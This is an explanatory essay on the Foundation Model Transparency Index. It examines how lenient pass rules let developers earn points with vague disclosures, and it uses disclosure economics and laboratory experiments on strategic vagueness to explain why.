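# Disclosure standards for foundation models: why vague transparency indicators reward unhelpful statements

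## What is a transparency indicator, and how does a developer score on it?

A foundation model is a large AI model that one organisation, the developer, trains on broad data and many others adapt to their own uses, from chatbots to coding tools. It is called a general-purpose AI model in European Union law. The developer knows far more about the model than anyone outside, and customers, researchers and governments have spent several years asking developers to disclose more. Whether a disclosure helps them depends heavily on its wording. If asked "What can your model do?", a developer can answer "text generation", which is true of every language model. It can also list the abilities it deliberately trained for, such as writing code, retrieving facts, working in languages other than English and operating software tools. Only the list helps a company that wants a model for a Spanish-language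 help desk.

The contrast comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI, or the Index), a scorecard that a team of academics, most of them at Stanford, Princeton and MIT, has published since 2023. Each edition grades major developers on 100 yes-or-no questions, called transparency indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives "text generation" as its example of a description too broad to be useful. That edition reworded the indicator so that a developer earns the point only by listing the abilities it trained the model to have.

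### The people, the training and the paperwork

Developers' models often reach the public through a deployer, a business or other organization that builds the model into its own product or work. The first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) counts cloud providers and companies that license a model as deployers. A deployer takes on some of the model's risks, so it has more use than an ordinary consumer for facts about training data or safety tests.

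Developers train a model in stages, and IBM lists four for its Granite models. The first two are rounds of pre-training, in which the model picks up general knowledge and language from an enormous body of text. The third is supervised fine-tuning on examples of instructions paired with good responses, and the fourth is reinforcement learning, which shifts the model towards outputs that people prefer. The last two stages make up post-training, in which a developer strengthens chosen abilities and shapes behaviour. The Index team asks about post-training in particular because the developer chooses its targets, whereas pre-training leaves a large model able to do a little of almost everything.

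Developers publish facts about their models in several kinds of document, and the names overlap. A model card is a short description that accompanies a release. Meta's card for Llama 4, for example, includes an estimate of the greenhouse gas emissions from training. A system card is usually longer and focuses more on safety. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* covers safety evaluations and external red teaming, in which outsiders attack the model to find its failures. A technical report reads like a research paper. IBM's includes nine pages of notes on its training datasets. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. Developers mostly decide what goes into these documents, and Wan and colleagues found that many companies publish a model card or technical report that leaves out essential facts about the model itself.

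The Index uses a fourth document, the transparency report. It is a form with 100 entries, one per indicator, so the developer does not choose the headings. Each entry contains the developer's answer, the graders' score of 1 or 0, and their reason for the score.

### One indicator, taken apart

An indicator has a name, a short definition, a set of notes and an example disclosure. For example, indicator 43 in the *IBM Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which hosts the Index, is called "Capabilities taxonomy". Its definition is whether the developer discloses the specific capabilities or tasks that it optimised for during post-training.

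The notes contain the pass rule, which determines whether an answer earns the point. For this indicator, the team first defines capabilities as specific and distinctive functions that the model can perform, and allows for developers who use other terms. Graders then award the point for a list of capabilities that the developer specifically optimised for in post-training, even if the final model lacks some of them. The example disclosure, an invented answer that would pass, has four items: coding, information retrieval and factuality, proficiency in languages other than English, and tool use.

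IBM passed by listing five capabilities it optimised for in post-training: instruction following, reasoning, code, math and safety. OpenAI supplied much more text and failed. Its entry in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes the launch announcement for its o3 model, which describes o3 as advancing the frontier in coding, math, science and visual perception, and adds system card passages about training the model to refuse certain requests. The graders gave it a zero because OpenAI had not disclosed the set of capabilities it optimised for in post-training. Mistral, a French developer, did not take part, so the Index team filled in the form from public sources. The team found an announcement that Mistral Medium 3 stands out in coding and in science and engineering tasks. Mistral also got a zero, and the graders explain in Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* that it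 had described what the model is good at without saying what it had trained the model for.

Some pass rules require a number. For "Data size", a developer must report the amount of training data in suitable units, to one significant figure, for each type of data, such as text or images. Other rules exclude specific answers. In the first two editions, a developer failed "Data sources" if it disclosed only "sourced from the Internet" or "licensed sources", according to a third-party copy of the rules on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Still other rules accepted any reasonable or meaningful description, even an incomplete one.

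Nearly all transparency indicators reward disclosure rather than good conduct. A developer can earn the "Risk thresholds" point either by stating the level of danger at which it would hold back a release or by stating that it has no such thresholds. IBM earned three points about human-made training data by reporting that it had not acquired any. On "Licensed data compensation", it gave only the form of payment, a licence fee, for three suppliers and said that its contract with a fourth forbade disclosure. The rule allows for that, and IBM got the point. Tech Policy Press' *Constructing Transparency Reporting for AI Foundation Models* describes these allowances as a recognition of cost, competition and liability. The allowances have limits. IBM scored zero on train-test overlap (the share of an evaluation's questions that also appeared in the training data) after admitting that it had not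 measured it. A few indicators require an action, such as publishing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work).

### From 100 points to one score

The arithmetic could hardly be simpler. Write *x*ᵢ = 1 if the developer earns indicator *i* and *x*ᵢ = 0 if it does not. The score is then

*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₁₀₀,

a whole number from 0 to 100. The team groups the indicators into three domains. In 2025 there were 34 "upstream" indicators, about the data, labour, computing power and money that go into a model; 30 "model" indicators, about its properties, abilities, risks and release; and 36 "downstream" ones, about who uses it, for what, and under which rules. IBM's score of 95 in that edition, the highest so far, consisted of 34 upstream points, 28 model points and 33 downstream points.

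Every indicator is worth one point, however hard it is to earn. In 2025, all 13 developers earned the point for publishing terms of use, and none earned the point for measuring and reporting train-test overlap for every published capability evaluation. A topic counts for more than another only if it has more indicators. Data acquisition has twelve, while accountability, which covers oversight bodies, whistleblower protection and commitments to governments, has three.

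There is also no partial credit. "Basic model properties" has five components (kinds of input, kinds of output, size, parts and architecture), and a developer must disclose all five to score. OpenAI's public documentation gave the kinds of input and output for o3 but not its size or architecture, so OpenAI scored zero, the same as if it had disclosed nothing. To find out whether a developer with a zero disclosed some of the information or none, a reader has to open the transparency report and read the graders' reason.

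### How the procedure changed over three editions

| Edition | Developers scored | Who gathered the answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The Index team, from public information | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The developers | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | The developers (7) and the Index team (6) | 41 |

For the first edition, the researchers picked ten developers and one flagship model for each, then searched the internet for information on each indicator under a fixed protocol. The results were reproducible because the information was already public. The researchers dropped this method six months later, and *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes its weaknesses. Searchers can miss information, and what they find may relate only indirectly to the indicator, which leaves more to the grader's judgement. Searching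 also takes a great deal of work and gives developers no occasion to disclose anything new.

So in 2024 the team kept the same 100 indicators and asked 19 developers to write the reports themselves, and 14 did. That year's form had a field for whether a fact was new to the public. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), for example, the entry for data size lists the answer "2.5 trillion tokens" (tokens are the word fragments that a model processes), a score of 1, and "No" under new disclosure. Developers revealed something new on an average of 16.6 indicators, so much of the jump from 37 to 58 came from information they released because the Index team had asked for it.

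In 2025, the team contacted 23 companies and seven agreed to report: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. That is 30%, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Of the companies that declined, one did not regard itself as an AI developer, another thought this type of transparency was wrong for a business that sells to enterprises, and a third was too busy. Some of the most important developers did not take part, so the researchers wrote reports for six of the non-participants: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. They searched by hand, as in 2023, and also ran an AI agent over the same kinds of source. For each company, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators on average and missed information that the humans had found on 8. It also returned material that only looked relevant,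 so a person checked everything it found.

The 2025 average thus combines answers gathered in two different ways. It also uses a largely new set of indicators, so the fall from 58 to 41 is a poor measure of how much developers' behaviour changed.

The scoring method has stayed much the same. Two researchers grade each answer independently and settle their differences by discussion. In 2025, the two graders scored 13 developers on 100 indicators each and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores before discussion.

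### Contesting a score

The first scores are provisional. Before publication, the team sends each company its scored report, and the company can object. In 2023 companies had two weeks to respond. All ten developers replied, and eight disputed particular scores. By 2024 this process had grown to several weeks of emails and video calls, in which companies could clarify their answers or add new information.

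In 2025 each company had one week for a first response, and many continued the exchange after that. Companies clarified, corrected or otherwise updated their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by an average of 9.71 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19. The vast majority of the changes resulted from what the companies sent in, and a small number came from the team's work to apply its criteria evenly across companies.

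Nearly ten points is a lot when the average final score was 41. Some of it comes from correcting errors, which any fair procedure needs to do. The exchange also lets a company try again after seeing which answers fell short and why. Wan and colleagues conclude that scores depend considerably on a company's effort. A low score can mean that a developer is secretive or that its staff lacked time for the form.

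### Who uses the scores

*Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the announcement of the first edition by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, says that when developers are opaque, businesses cannot tell whether it is safe to build on a model, academics cannot rely on it for research, policymakers cannot design sensible rules, and consumers cannot learn its limits or seek redress for harm. In 2023 the researchers advised deployers to use their leverage as paying customers to press for disclosure when choosing a model or negotiating the contract. Wan and colleagues add journalists and investors to the index's audience, and report that the first edition influenced the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and a bill in the US Congress. Developers use the scores too. IBM cited its result in a sponsored article for public-sector readers to support its claim to be transparent.

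Some evidence suggests that indicators change what companies publish. The clearest case is the new disclosures of 2024, and security disclosures are another. An earlier study of voluntary commitments to the US government found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing by the end of 2024 about how they protect model weights from theft. The 2025 Index had an indicator for this, and 8 of its 13 developers earned the point. Wan and colleagues attribute the better result to new disclosures that the Index prompted, although the before-and-after comparison is imperfect because the two groups of companies differ.

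If companies write their transparency reports with the indicators in mind, the exact wording of each pass rule matters a great deal. Staff have four weeks to prepare a report, with up to two more on request, and they can see the rule for every point as they write. If a rule requires a figure, they have to find it, but if it accepts any clear description, "text generation" may be enough. A buyer who sees only the total score cannot tell which kind of answer earned the point.

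## Why can a vague statement earn the same point as an informative one?

An indicator gives no partial or extra credit, so every answer that passes earns the same point. A sentence copied from a product page may be just enough to pass. A much better answer can take weeks, because staff have to gather the facts, check them and get permission to publish. A company that wants the point and has no other reason to go into detail will give the passing answer that takes the least work.

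A formula makes the limits of this argument clearer. Suppose a company is choosing a statement *s*. Let *v*(*s*) be whatever it gains from the statement apart from the score, such as an easier sale, and *c*(*s*) what the statement costs it. Let *B* be the value of the point, and let *p*(*s*) be 1 if the statement passes and 0 if it does not. The company picks the *s* that makes

*v*(*s*) + *B* × *p*(*s*) − *c*(*s*)

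as large as possible. For all passing statements the middle term is the same, *B*, so it has no effect on the choice among them. The point can draw a silent company over the line but cannot draw it any further. Companies may still be specific for reasons of their own, for example because a large customer insists.

Bommasani and colleagues had good reasons for scoring the Index this way. They found a single sharp distinction easier to grade than a scale, and a narrow criterion left less room for opinion. They conceded that finer scoring might capture valuable information that theirs left out. Under their general rule, a developer with "overly vague" documentation would get no point, but the rules for particular indicators were often more lenient.

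### The old capabilities rule

In the first two editions, graders gave the "Capabilities description" point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". The notes on Hugging Face already called for specific and distinctive functions. A strict reading would exclude "text generation", but graders read the notes less strictly.

In 2023, nine of the ten developers earned the point for describing their model's capabilities. The exception was Meta, the highest scorer overall with 54 points. Meta did earn the points for demonstrating those capabilities, testing them, and reporting the tests in enough detail for others to reproduce. Amazon, the lowest scorer with 12, earned the description point but none of those three.

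Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), the scoring record for GPT-4, gives the graders' reasons for each score. It belongs to the second edition but relies largely on documents from 2023. The table lists what earned OpenAI the point on three indicators with nearly identical pass rules.

| Indicator | Developers that passed in 2023 (of 10) | What OpenAI had published about GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities description | 9 | Advanced reasoning, more useful responses, general knowledge and problem solving |
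| Limitations description | 8 | Not fully reliable, has a limited context window, does not learn from experience |
| Risks description | 6 | Can produce harmful content, reflect social biases and write insecure code |

The limitations and risks applied to almost every large language model of the time. Every model has a limited context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), but a buyer with 200-page contracts to process needs to know its size. "More useful responses" is not a function, and nobody can check the claim without knowing what the responses are being compared with.

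At least seven of the 100 rules accepted an answer that was "potentially incomplete", including those for the model's architecture, its software frameworks and its environmental impact beyond carbon emissions. Graders also gave three developers of openly released models the point for disclosing how many applications depend on their model, because Hugging Face's website shows which of the small apps it hosts use each model. Bommasani and colleagues call that a poor proxy for the real number.

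The same kind of sentence failed under a stricter rule. OpenAI's technical report states that GPT-4 learned from licensed, created and publicly available data, "which may include publicly available personal information". The graders gave this a zero because the rule required developers to relate personal information to some breakdown of the data. They also gave a zero to the report's statement that the training data was partly public and partly licensed from third parties. In both cases, the developer, the model and the level of vagueness are much the same as in the table, and the main difference is the pass rule.

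Comparing pass rates across indicators is less conclusive. Only one of the ten developers passed the "Data sources" indicator, which excluded stock phrases such as "licensed sources", and only two passed the model size indicator, which required a number. But developers also have commercial and legal reasons to keep those facts secret, so strict wording may explain only part of the difference.

The scores fit the idea that companies disclose what takes little effort. Nine developers described their model's capabilities, eight demonstrated them, six reported evaluations, five reported evaluations that graders judged reproducible, and three had evaluations by outsiders. Seven developers described their mitigations, the steps they take to make a model less risky, but none gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat a test of them. Even the descriptions lacked detail, and Bommasani and colleagues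 found that the link between the risks a developer listed and its mitigations was often vague or missing.

### An illustration: eight models and one buyer

In a hypothetical example, a company wants a language model to answer help-desk customers in Spanish and look up their orders in a database. It is considering eight models and has no favourite. All eight developers answer questions truthfully.

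If every developer says its model can generate text, the company still has eight candidates. If each developer instead lists the abilities it trained for, and only two of the lists include both Spanish and the use of software tools, the company can rule out the other six models.

Information theory, the mathematics of communication, has a measure for the difference. If a buyer has *N* equally likely candidates before reading a statement and *k* afterwards, the statement carries

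log₂(*N* / *k*) bits.

A statement that is true of all eight candidate models earns one point, and so does a statement that is true of only two. The first carries log₂(8/8) = 0 bits of information, and the second carries log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. Each bit halves the list of candidates, so two bits cut it from eight to two.

Total scores can mislead even more than single points. If one developer passes ten indicators with statements that are true of all eight models, and another passes four with statements that are each true of only two, the first developer leads by ten points to four. Yet a buyer who read all ten of its answers would learn nothing that distinguishes its model from the others.

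### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose that before any index exists, the companies that publish a list of their model's capabilities are mostly companies with a habit of openness. Publishing a list is then a fair sign that a company is open. Once an index counts these lists and the count affects a company's reputation, secretive companies publish them too, and write them to satisfy whoever is counting. The number of lists rises without any increase in openness, and the count no longer distinguishes open companies from secretive ones.

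Goodhart's law became relevant in 2024, when companies began to write their own reports knowing the rules. The 2023 scores are not evidence of it. The team graded only what developers had made public by 15 September 2023, before the first edition came out, so companies had not written their documents to match the published scorecard. Uninformative statements earned points that year because the team applied loose rules to ordinary company documents, such as the product page OpenAI wrote to promote GPT-4.

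### The 2023 critique

Critics predicted this within weeks. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, Lambert (2023) and co-authors SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron argue that transparency is valuable as a means to other things, such as accountability. They say the Index adds up points mostly without considering what harm each disclosure would help prevent, which encourages companies to pursue a higher total. They call the result a mostly "pay-to-win game" because a company can raise its score by hiring full-time staff to write public documentation for every item on the checklist, even if that documentation is not serious and is probably of little value to anyone. They expect projects that cannot afford such staff to lose.

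The critics had a stake in the matter, because they had worked on BLOOMZ, an open model they thought the Index had scored too low, or had ties to institutions that had worked on it. But their argument does not depend on that, and its main example can be checked against the scoring records. They point out that GPT-4 got 50% of the points for "Methods" and for "Model Basics", although OpenAI had revealed "no non-trivial details" about how it made the model.

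The critics have the percentages right. GPT-4 passed two of the four Methods indicators. One required a "clear and complete" description of the stages of development, and the graders accepted a list of pre-training, reinforcement learning from human feedback and some further steering of the model. The other covered the objective of each stage, and the graders accepted "some characterization" of its purpose. Anyone who followed the field could have guessed most of this. Since OpenAI withheld the training method itself, the critics are largely right that these two points rewarded very little disclosure.

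The critics' case is weaker on Model Basics. GPT-4 passed three of the six indicators there: kinds of input, kinds of output, and having a central document with the key facts. None of these is about how OpenAI made the model. GPT-4 scored zero on size, components and architecture, which are closer to the critics' complaint. The architecture score shows that graders did sometimes reject a vague statement under a loose rule. OpenAI had described GPT-4 as a "Transformer-style model" that predicts the next token, which is true of nearly every language model.

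Some of the easy points rewarded informative statements. OpenAI states in one sentence of its report that GPT-4 takes in text and images and produces text. GPT-4 was the only one of the ten models in the 2023 Index that accepted images, so the part about input carries log₂(10/1), or about 3.3 bits. Nine of the ten produced text, so the part about output carries log₂(10/9), or about 0.15 bits. Each part earned one point. The statement about input took OpenAI almost no effort, and a buyer who needed a model to read photographs could have based a decision on it.

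The critics also compare disclosures about risk to a gun company handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries, which would not make the company more transparent. The comparison fits the answer that earned GPT-4 its point on risks, because that answer could describe language models in general. It would not fit a figure for how often GPT-4 produces insecure code, which would be specific to that model in the way a misfire rate is specific to a particular gun.

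Equal weighting lets easy points offset points that are harder to earn. In a revised version of the critique on the blog of EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, the critics count three of the 100 points as covering what they consider the two most basic questions about a model: whether outsiders can get its weights and its training data. By that count, a developer could withhold both and make up the lost points with three paragraphs that satisfy other indicators.

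The critics' charge that paid writers can win points is true of only part of the scorecard in the first two editions. Some indicators required text, such as a description of risks, which a writer can produce in an afternoon. Others required facts, such as the number of chips used in training, which a writer can't supply unless someone at the company looks it up and agrees to release it.

### What the Index team conceded

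*The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the first paper, warns under the heading "Transparency can be gamified" that companies can turn disclosure into a game whose object is not necessarily to share valuable information. A footnote cites Goodhart's law. The critics quote the same warning from the original paper and complain that the team listed the objection and then built an index that was open to it. The original paper also describes the indicators for capabilities and limitations as "very generous" and says this partly explains the high scores in those areas.

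In 2025, Wan and colleagues went further and acknowledged that past editions of their index had given points for "not useful" disclosures on several indicators, including the capabilities indicator, which they reworded.

### The case for lenient rules

A low bar has advantages in a field where many companies disclose nothing. In 2023, three of the ten developers scored zero on all 32 indicators about data, labour and computing power. Such a company has little reason to start disclosing if partial answers earn nothing, but accepting them gives it an easy first point.

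The second edition used the same rules and produced much new information. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), at least one developer scored on 96 of the 100 indicators, compared with 82 the year before. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, roughly half of all their points came from information they had never published before. The change of method that year also contributed, so these gains were not due to lenient rules alone.

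The scoring was also lenient because the field was young. Developers used different terms for the same things and had no agreed list of capabilities, risks or software dependencies to report against. A rule that required one particular list might have failed an honest developer for using different terms. According to the notes, the first version of the Index accepted an incomplete answer on software frameworks because no standard list existed.

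A generous rule also makes a zero more informative. Four developers, including Google and Amazon, failed the risks indicator in 2023. Because the bar was so low, a reader could conclude that they had published almost nothing on the subject that graders could find. A reader learns much less from a one on the same indicator. Under a demanding rule, a pass is more informative than a fail, because a nearly complete answer can also fail.

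Supporters of lenient rules can also argue that they are easy to apply consistently, because graders need only check whether a developer has addressed the subject. The evidence is mixed. In 2023 the two graders agreed on 85.2% of scores. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement), was 0.67, which counts as substantial. The agreement rate was almost the same in 2024 and about four points higher in 2025, under rules that were often stricter. The graders had more practice by then and were scoring different companies, so stricter rules may not have caused the improvement, but they evidently did not prevent it. Graders need more judgement to apply words such as "clear", "meaningful" and "reasonable" than to check for a required number.

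The first disclosures of 2024 are the strongest part of the case, and many of them were made under rules that were lenient in only one respect. Wan and colleagues report that the new information was concentrated in three areas: human labour in the making of training data, the computing power used in training, and usage policies. Several companies stated that they used no human labour for data, which is a short but definite answer. Several gave figures for computing power for the first time, including AI21 Labs, which reported 6.00 × 10²³ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. No developer had earned that point in 2023. To earn it, a company could give one rounded figure with no breakdown by stage of training, but it had to give a figure. The capabilities rule had no such requirement, so a company could pass by describing its model as giving "more useful responses".

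## Why do developers choose vague statements, and do readers see through them?

In the simplest economic theory of disclosure, a seller gains nothing by being vague. The economist Paul Milgrom presents this result in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), noting that the argument is essentially Sanford Grossman's. In Milgrom's model, a salesman may conceal facts about a product but may not misreport them. If buyers assume the worst about whatever he leaves out, he does best to reveal everything that matters to the purchase.

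### How silence unravels

Suppose six developers have each tested their model on Spanish help-desk questions, and their scores are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Buyers know the six scores but not which developer got which, and they pay in proportion to the score they expect. A developer can publish its score or stay silent.

If all six stay silent, buyers expect the average, 2.5, from each of them. The developers with 3, 4 and 5 can do better by publishing. Buyers then infer that the silent developers have 0, 1 or 2 and lower their expectation to 1, which gives the developer with 2 a reason to publish too.

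| Scores of the silent developers | What buyers expect from silence | Who then publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.5 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nobody |

Economists call this unravelling. Only the worst developer is still silent at the end, and buyers know its score too.

Vague statements do not stop the process. The developer with a 2 could truthfully publish "at least 2", but a sceptical buyer reasons that a developer with a 3 would have said "at least 3", and so infers a 2. In Milgrom's example, a buyer who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard may infer that it does not exceed it by much. "Can generate text" fits all six models, so a sceptical buyer treats it as silence and expects a 0.

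### Where the assumptions fail for AI developers

The first assumption is that sellers cannot lie, either because buyers can test the product or because the law punishes false advertising. Buyers can test whether a model answers in Spanish, but almost nobody outside the developer can check a statement about where the training data came from.

Full disclosure also requires that developers lose nothing by publishing, which is rarely the case. Suppose each of the six developers loses the equivalent of 1.25 points by publishing, through staff time or what competitors learn. At first, only the developers with 4 and 5 points gain by publishing, since they keep 2.75 and 3.75 and silence is worth 2.5. Buyers then expect 1.5 from the other four, so the developer with 3 publishes and keeps 1.75. Silence is now worth 1, and the developer with 2 would keep only 0.75 by publishing. The process therefore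 stops with three of the six silent, even though every buyer is fully sceptical.

Milgrom also assumes that buyers can tell when a seller is withholding information, but in AI they often can't. If a developer publishes nothing about train-test overlap, buyers don't know whether it measured the overlap and disliked the result or never measured it, so the developer can withhold a bad result without revealing that it has one.

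Buyers also have limited time. In one version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A launch announcement with a handful of benchmark results fits that description. A rational buyer would assume that the unreported results are no better than the worst reported one, but few buyers know how many tests the developer ran.

The last assumption, that every reader is sceptical, is the one that economists have tested most directly in the laboratory.

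### An experiment on vague statements

*Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) starts from a model by Jeanne Hagenbach and Frédéric Koessler with two kinds of reader. Sophisticated readers assume the worst. Naive readers take silence to mean an average score and a range to mean its midpoint. If a developer with a score of 2 says "between 2 and 5", a sophisticated reader guesses 2 and a naive one guesses 3.5.

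Let *t* be the true score and *λ* the share of readers who are naive. A developer that says "between *t* and 5" gets an average guess of

(1 − *λ*) × *t* + *λ* × (*t* + 5)/2 = *t* + *λ*(5 − *t*)/2.

The last term is what a developer gains by being vague. It is zero if no readers are naive, and larger for developers with worse scores. If half the readers are naive, readers' average guess for the developer with a score of 2 is 2.75.

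If a rule instead allows only exact scores or silence, and half the readers are naive, the developers with 0 and 1 stay silent and the other four publish. Fewer developers disclose than when vague ranges are allowed, but readers' typical error falls from about 0.63 points to about 0.42. Deversi and colleagues prove that requiring precision improves readers' average accuracy whatever the share of naive readers. Sophisticated readers do slightly worse, because they could work out the exact score behind every range but cannot tell which silent developer scored 0 and which scored 1.

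A 2017 laboratory experiment in Munich tested this with 158 people over eight sessions. Each participant was a sender or a reader for all 15 rounds, with a new random partner each round. The sender saw a number from 0 to 5 and earned more the higher the reader guessed, while the reader earned more for an accurate guess. In one group of 80 people, senders could state any range that contained their number, while in the other group of 78, they could state only the exact number or nothing. After every round, both sides learned the true number and the guess.

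Most senders learned to use vagueness to their advantage. The most common message from senders with a 3 was "3 to 5", and from senders with a 4 it was "4 to 5". Senders disclosed something in 75% of rounds when they could use ranges and in 51.5% when they had to be exact.

When a message left several numbers possible, readers guessed too high. Their average guess was a quarter of the way up the range, while the true number was about an eighth of the way up. They did not make this mistake when the message gave an exact number. Deversi and colleagues class 57% of the readers as sophisticated and the other 43% as naive. A reader counted as naive after choosing the midpoint in as few as 15% of the rounds without an exact number, so the naive readers were not all fooled every time.

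There is good evidence that precision helps naive readers, but weaker evidence that it helps readers overall. Naive readers' average error was about 0.25 points smaller when senders had to be exact. Across all readers, the improvement was only 0.06 points, which could easily be chance. It rose to 0.16 points and became statistically significant when the researchers kept only the 70% of rounds in which senders followed the most profitable strategy. They chose that restriction after seeing the data, which weakens the result, but their reason was sensible. A company is unlikely to leave out the best result on the market, yet senders with a 5 stayed silent in 12 rounds, 11 of them in the exact-number group, and their silence caused very large errors.

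### Silence and needless complexity

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested plain silence in an experiment and found the same pattern, with senders disclosing good news and withholding bad news. Senders withheld more when they expected readers to be trusting, and on average they judged readers correctly. Many readers were not sceptical enough unless they got repeated feedback. The exact-number group in Munich followed this design, and readers there placed a silent sender a third of the way up the scale on average, when the right answer was a quarter.

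A developer that can't be silent or vague can still disclose the fact in a form that few people can understand. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) studied this with 294 people at Harvard Business School's laboratory, who each played 30 rounds and switched between the roles of sender and reader. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully, but could choose to have the computer present it as a sum of up to 20 positive and negative numbers. The reader had 60 seconds to add them up and guess the secret number.

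Senders whose secret number was 1 or 2 chose a sum of at least 15 numbers more than 72% of the time. Senders whose secret number was 9 or 10 chose a sum of five or fewer numbers about as often. On average, readers overestimated a secret 1 by 1.18 and a secret 2 by 0.94.

Arithmetic errors, rather than trust, explain part of why readers overestimate low numbers. Guesses cannot go below 1, so errors about low numbers mostly push them up. Jin and colleagues simulated readers who make arithmetic errors but are properly sceptical of long sums, and these simulated readers overestimated low numbers nearly as much as real readers did. Unlike real readers, they did not slightly overestimate middling numbers. Adding overconfidence about arithmetic to the simulation brought its results much closer to those of real readers.

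The participants' answers after the game support this explanation. They estimated that the secret number behind the longest sums had averaged 2.5. It had actually averaged 3.6, so on average they were, if anything, too suspicious of complicated reports. Yet during the game they had guessed 4.2 on average for those same reports. People can know that complicated reports tend to contain bad news and still trust their own quick reading of a particular one. Feedback after every round did not fix the problem, and senders with low numbers used complexity more as the game went on.

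A buyer with an afternoon to read a long system card is in a similar position, but the developer may have had good reasons for making it long. The experiment excludes those reasons by design, so we can't use it to estimate how much of the length of real documents is strategic.

### Can students stand in for companies and buyers?

Companies are probably shrewder senders than students. Deversi and colleagues make this point about professional marketers and lawyers, who have more practice and more money at stake than students earning about €15 for a 45-minute session. Across all senders in Munich, the average guess was only slightly higher when senders could use ranges (2.85 against 2.66), a difference that could be chance. Among senders who used the most profitable strategy, the average guess was 3.40 with ranges allowed and 2.87 without. The laboratory results may therefore understate how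 much a well-advised company can gain from vagueness.

It is harder to tell whether professional buyers see through vague statements. They have more experience than students, and they can try the model, question the sales staff and write promises into a contract, none of which the experiments allowed. Sophisticated readers may also penalise spin. IR Impact's *The negative side of positive language* (2014) describes an experiment in which MBA students judged a company's earnings from its disclosures. When the text was hard to read, positive language raised the estimates of less sophisticated students and lowered those of more sophisticated ones.

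But the readers in Munich improved with feedback that buyers seldom get. They were shown the true number every time, and their average guess fell from 32% of the way up the range in the first five rounds to 19% in the last five. A company that chooses a language model once a year may never find out what the developer knew. Higher stakes don't guarantee careful choices either. Jin and colleagues cite work by Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor on 23,894 employees of one US firm, most of whom chose a health plan that was worse than another available plan no matter what happened to them.

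The graders of a transparency index are expert readers who may see that a statement contains very little information, but they can withhold the point only if the pass rule allows it. When a lenient rule gives a nearly empty description the full point, anyone who relies on the score, however sceptical, is in the position of a naive reader.

### What developers gain or risk, subject by subject

In the theory, the only audience is a buyer. An AI developer also writes for competitors, regulators and people who might sue it, and how much each one matters depends on the subject.

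Capability results help to sell a model, so developers have good reason to publish them. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to disclose these evaluations but often explain too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat them. Buyers then see a flattering result without the details they would need to discount it. Developers have less reason to publish a list of the abilities they trained for, because it also reveals what they didn't train for. A list of coding, mathematics and science gives the Spanish help desk a reason to look elsewhere, while a general claim to lead the field does not.

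Risks are more delicate to disclose. If a developer reports that its model wrote insecure code in 12% of internal tests, customers could use the figure, but so could a lawyer trying to prove that the developer knew about the problem. By saying only that "the model may write insecure code," the developer admits much less and can still point to the statement later as a warning. A cautious legal department might therefore prefer the general statement to either giving the figure or saying nothing. Jin and colleagues list litigation risk among the reasons economists have given for incomplete disclosure.

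With training data, the risk of a lawsuit can matter more to a developer than what buyers think. Copyright owners have sued several developers, and Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. Naming a dataset helps every rights holder whose work is in it decide whether to sue. Even if every buyer took silence to mean that a developer had used unlicensed books, the developer would stay silent if a lawsuit would cost more than the lost sales. It may also lose few sales if its main competitors are silent too, because sceptical buyers would have no better option.

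Something similar may explain the behaviour of the largest companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, finished in the exact middle of the 2025 Index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low rank but have little incentive to stand out for openness. Unravelling begins when the seller with the best product discloses because it loses money if buyers can't distinguish it from the others. If a leading developer sells just as much without disclosing, it has no such reason to go first, and unravelling doesn't begin.

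### Do enterprise customers press for more?

The three highest scorers of 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues put Amazon in the same category and report that these four companies are considerably more transparent than those that sell to consumers or to both groups.

One hypothesis is that business customers ask for more detail than consumers do. A bank that builds a model into its own service may have to answer for the model's mistakes. It employs people to read the documentation, and its contract may be large enough that the developer will work to win it. A consumer paying a small monthly fee has little to gain from studying a technical report and no way to negotiate. The theory of unravelling depends on sceptical readers with bargaining power, and businesses are more likely than consumers to be such readers.

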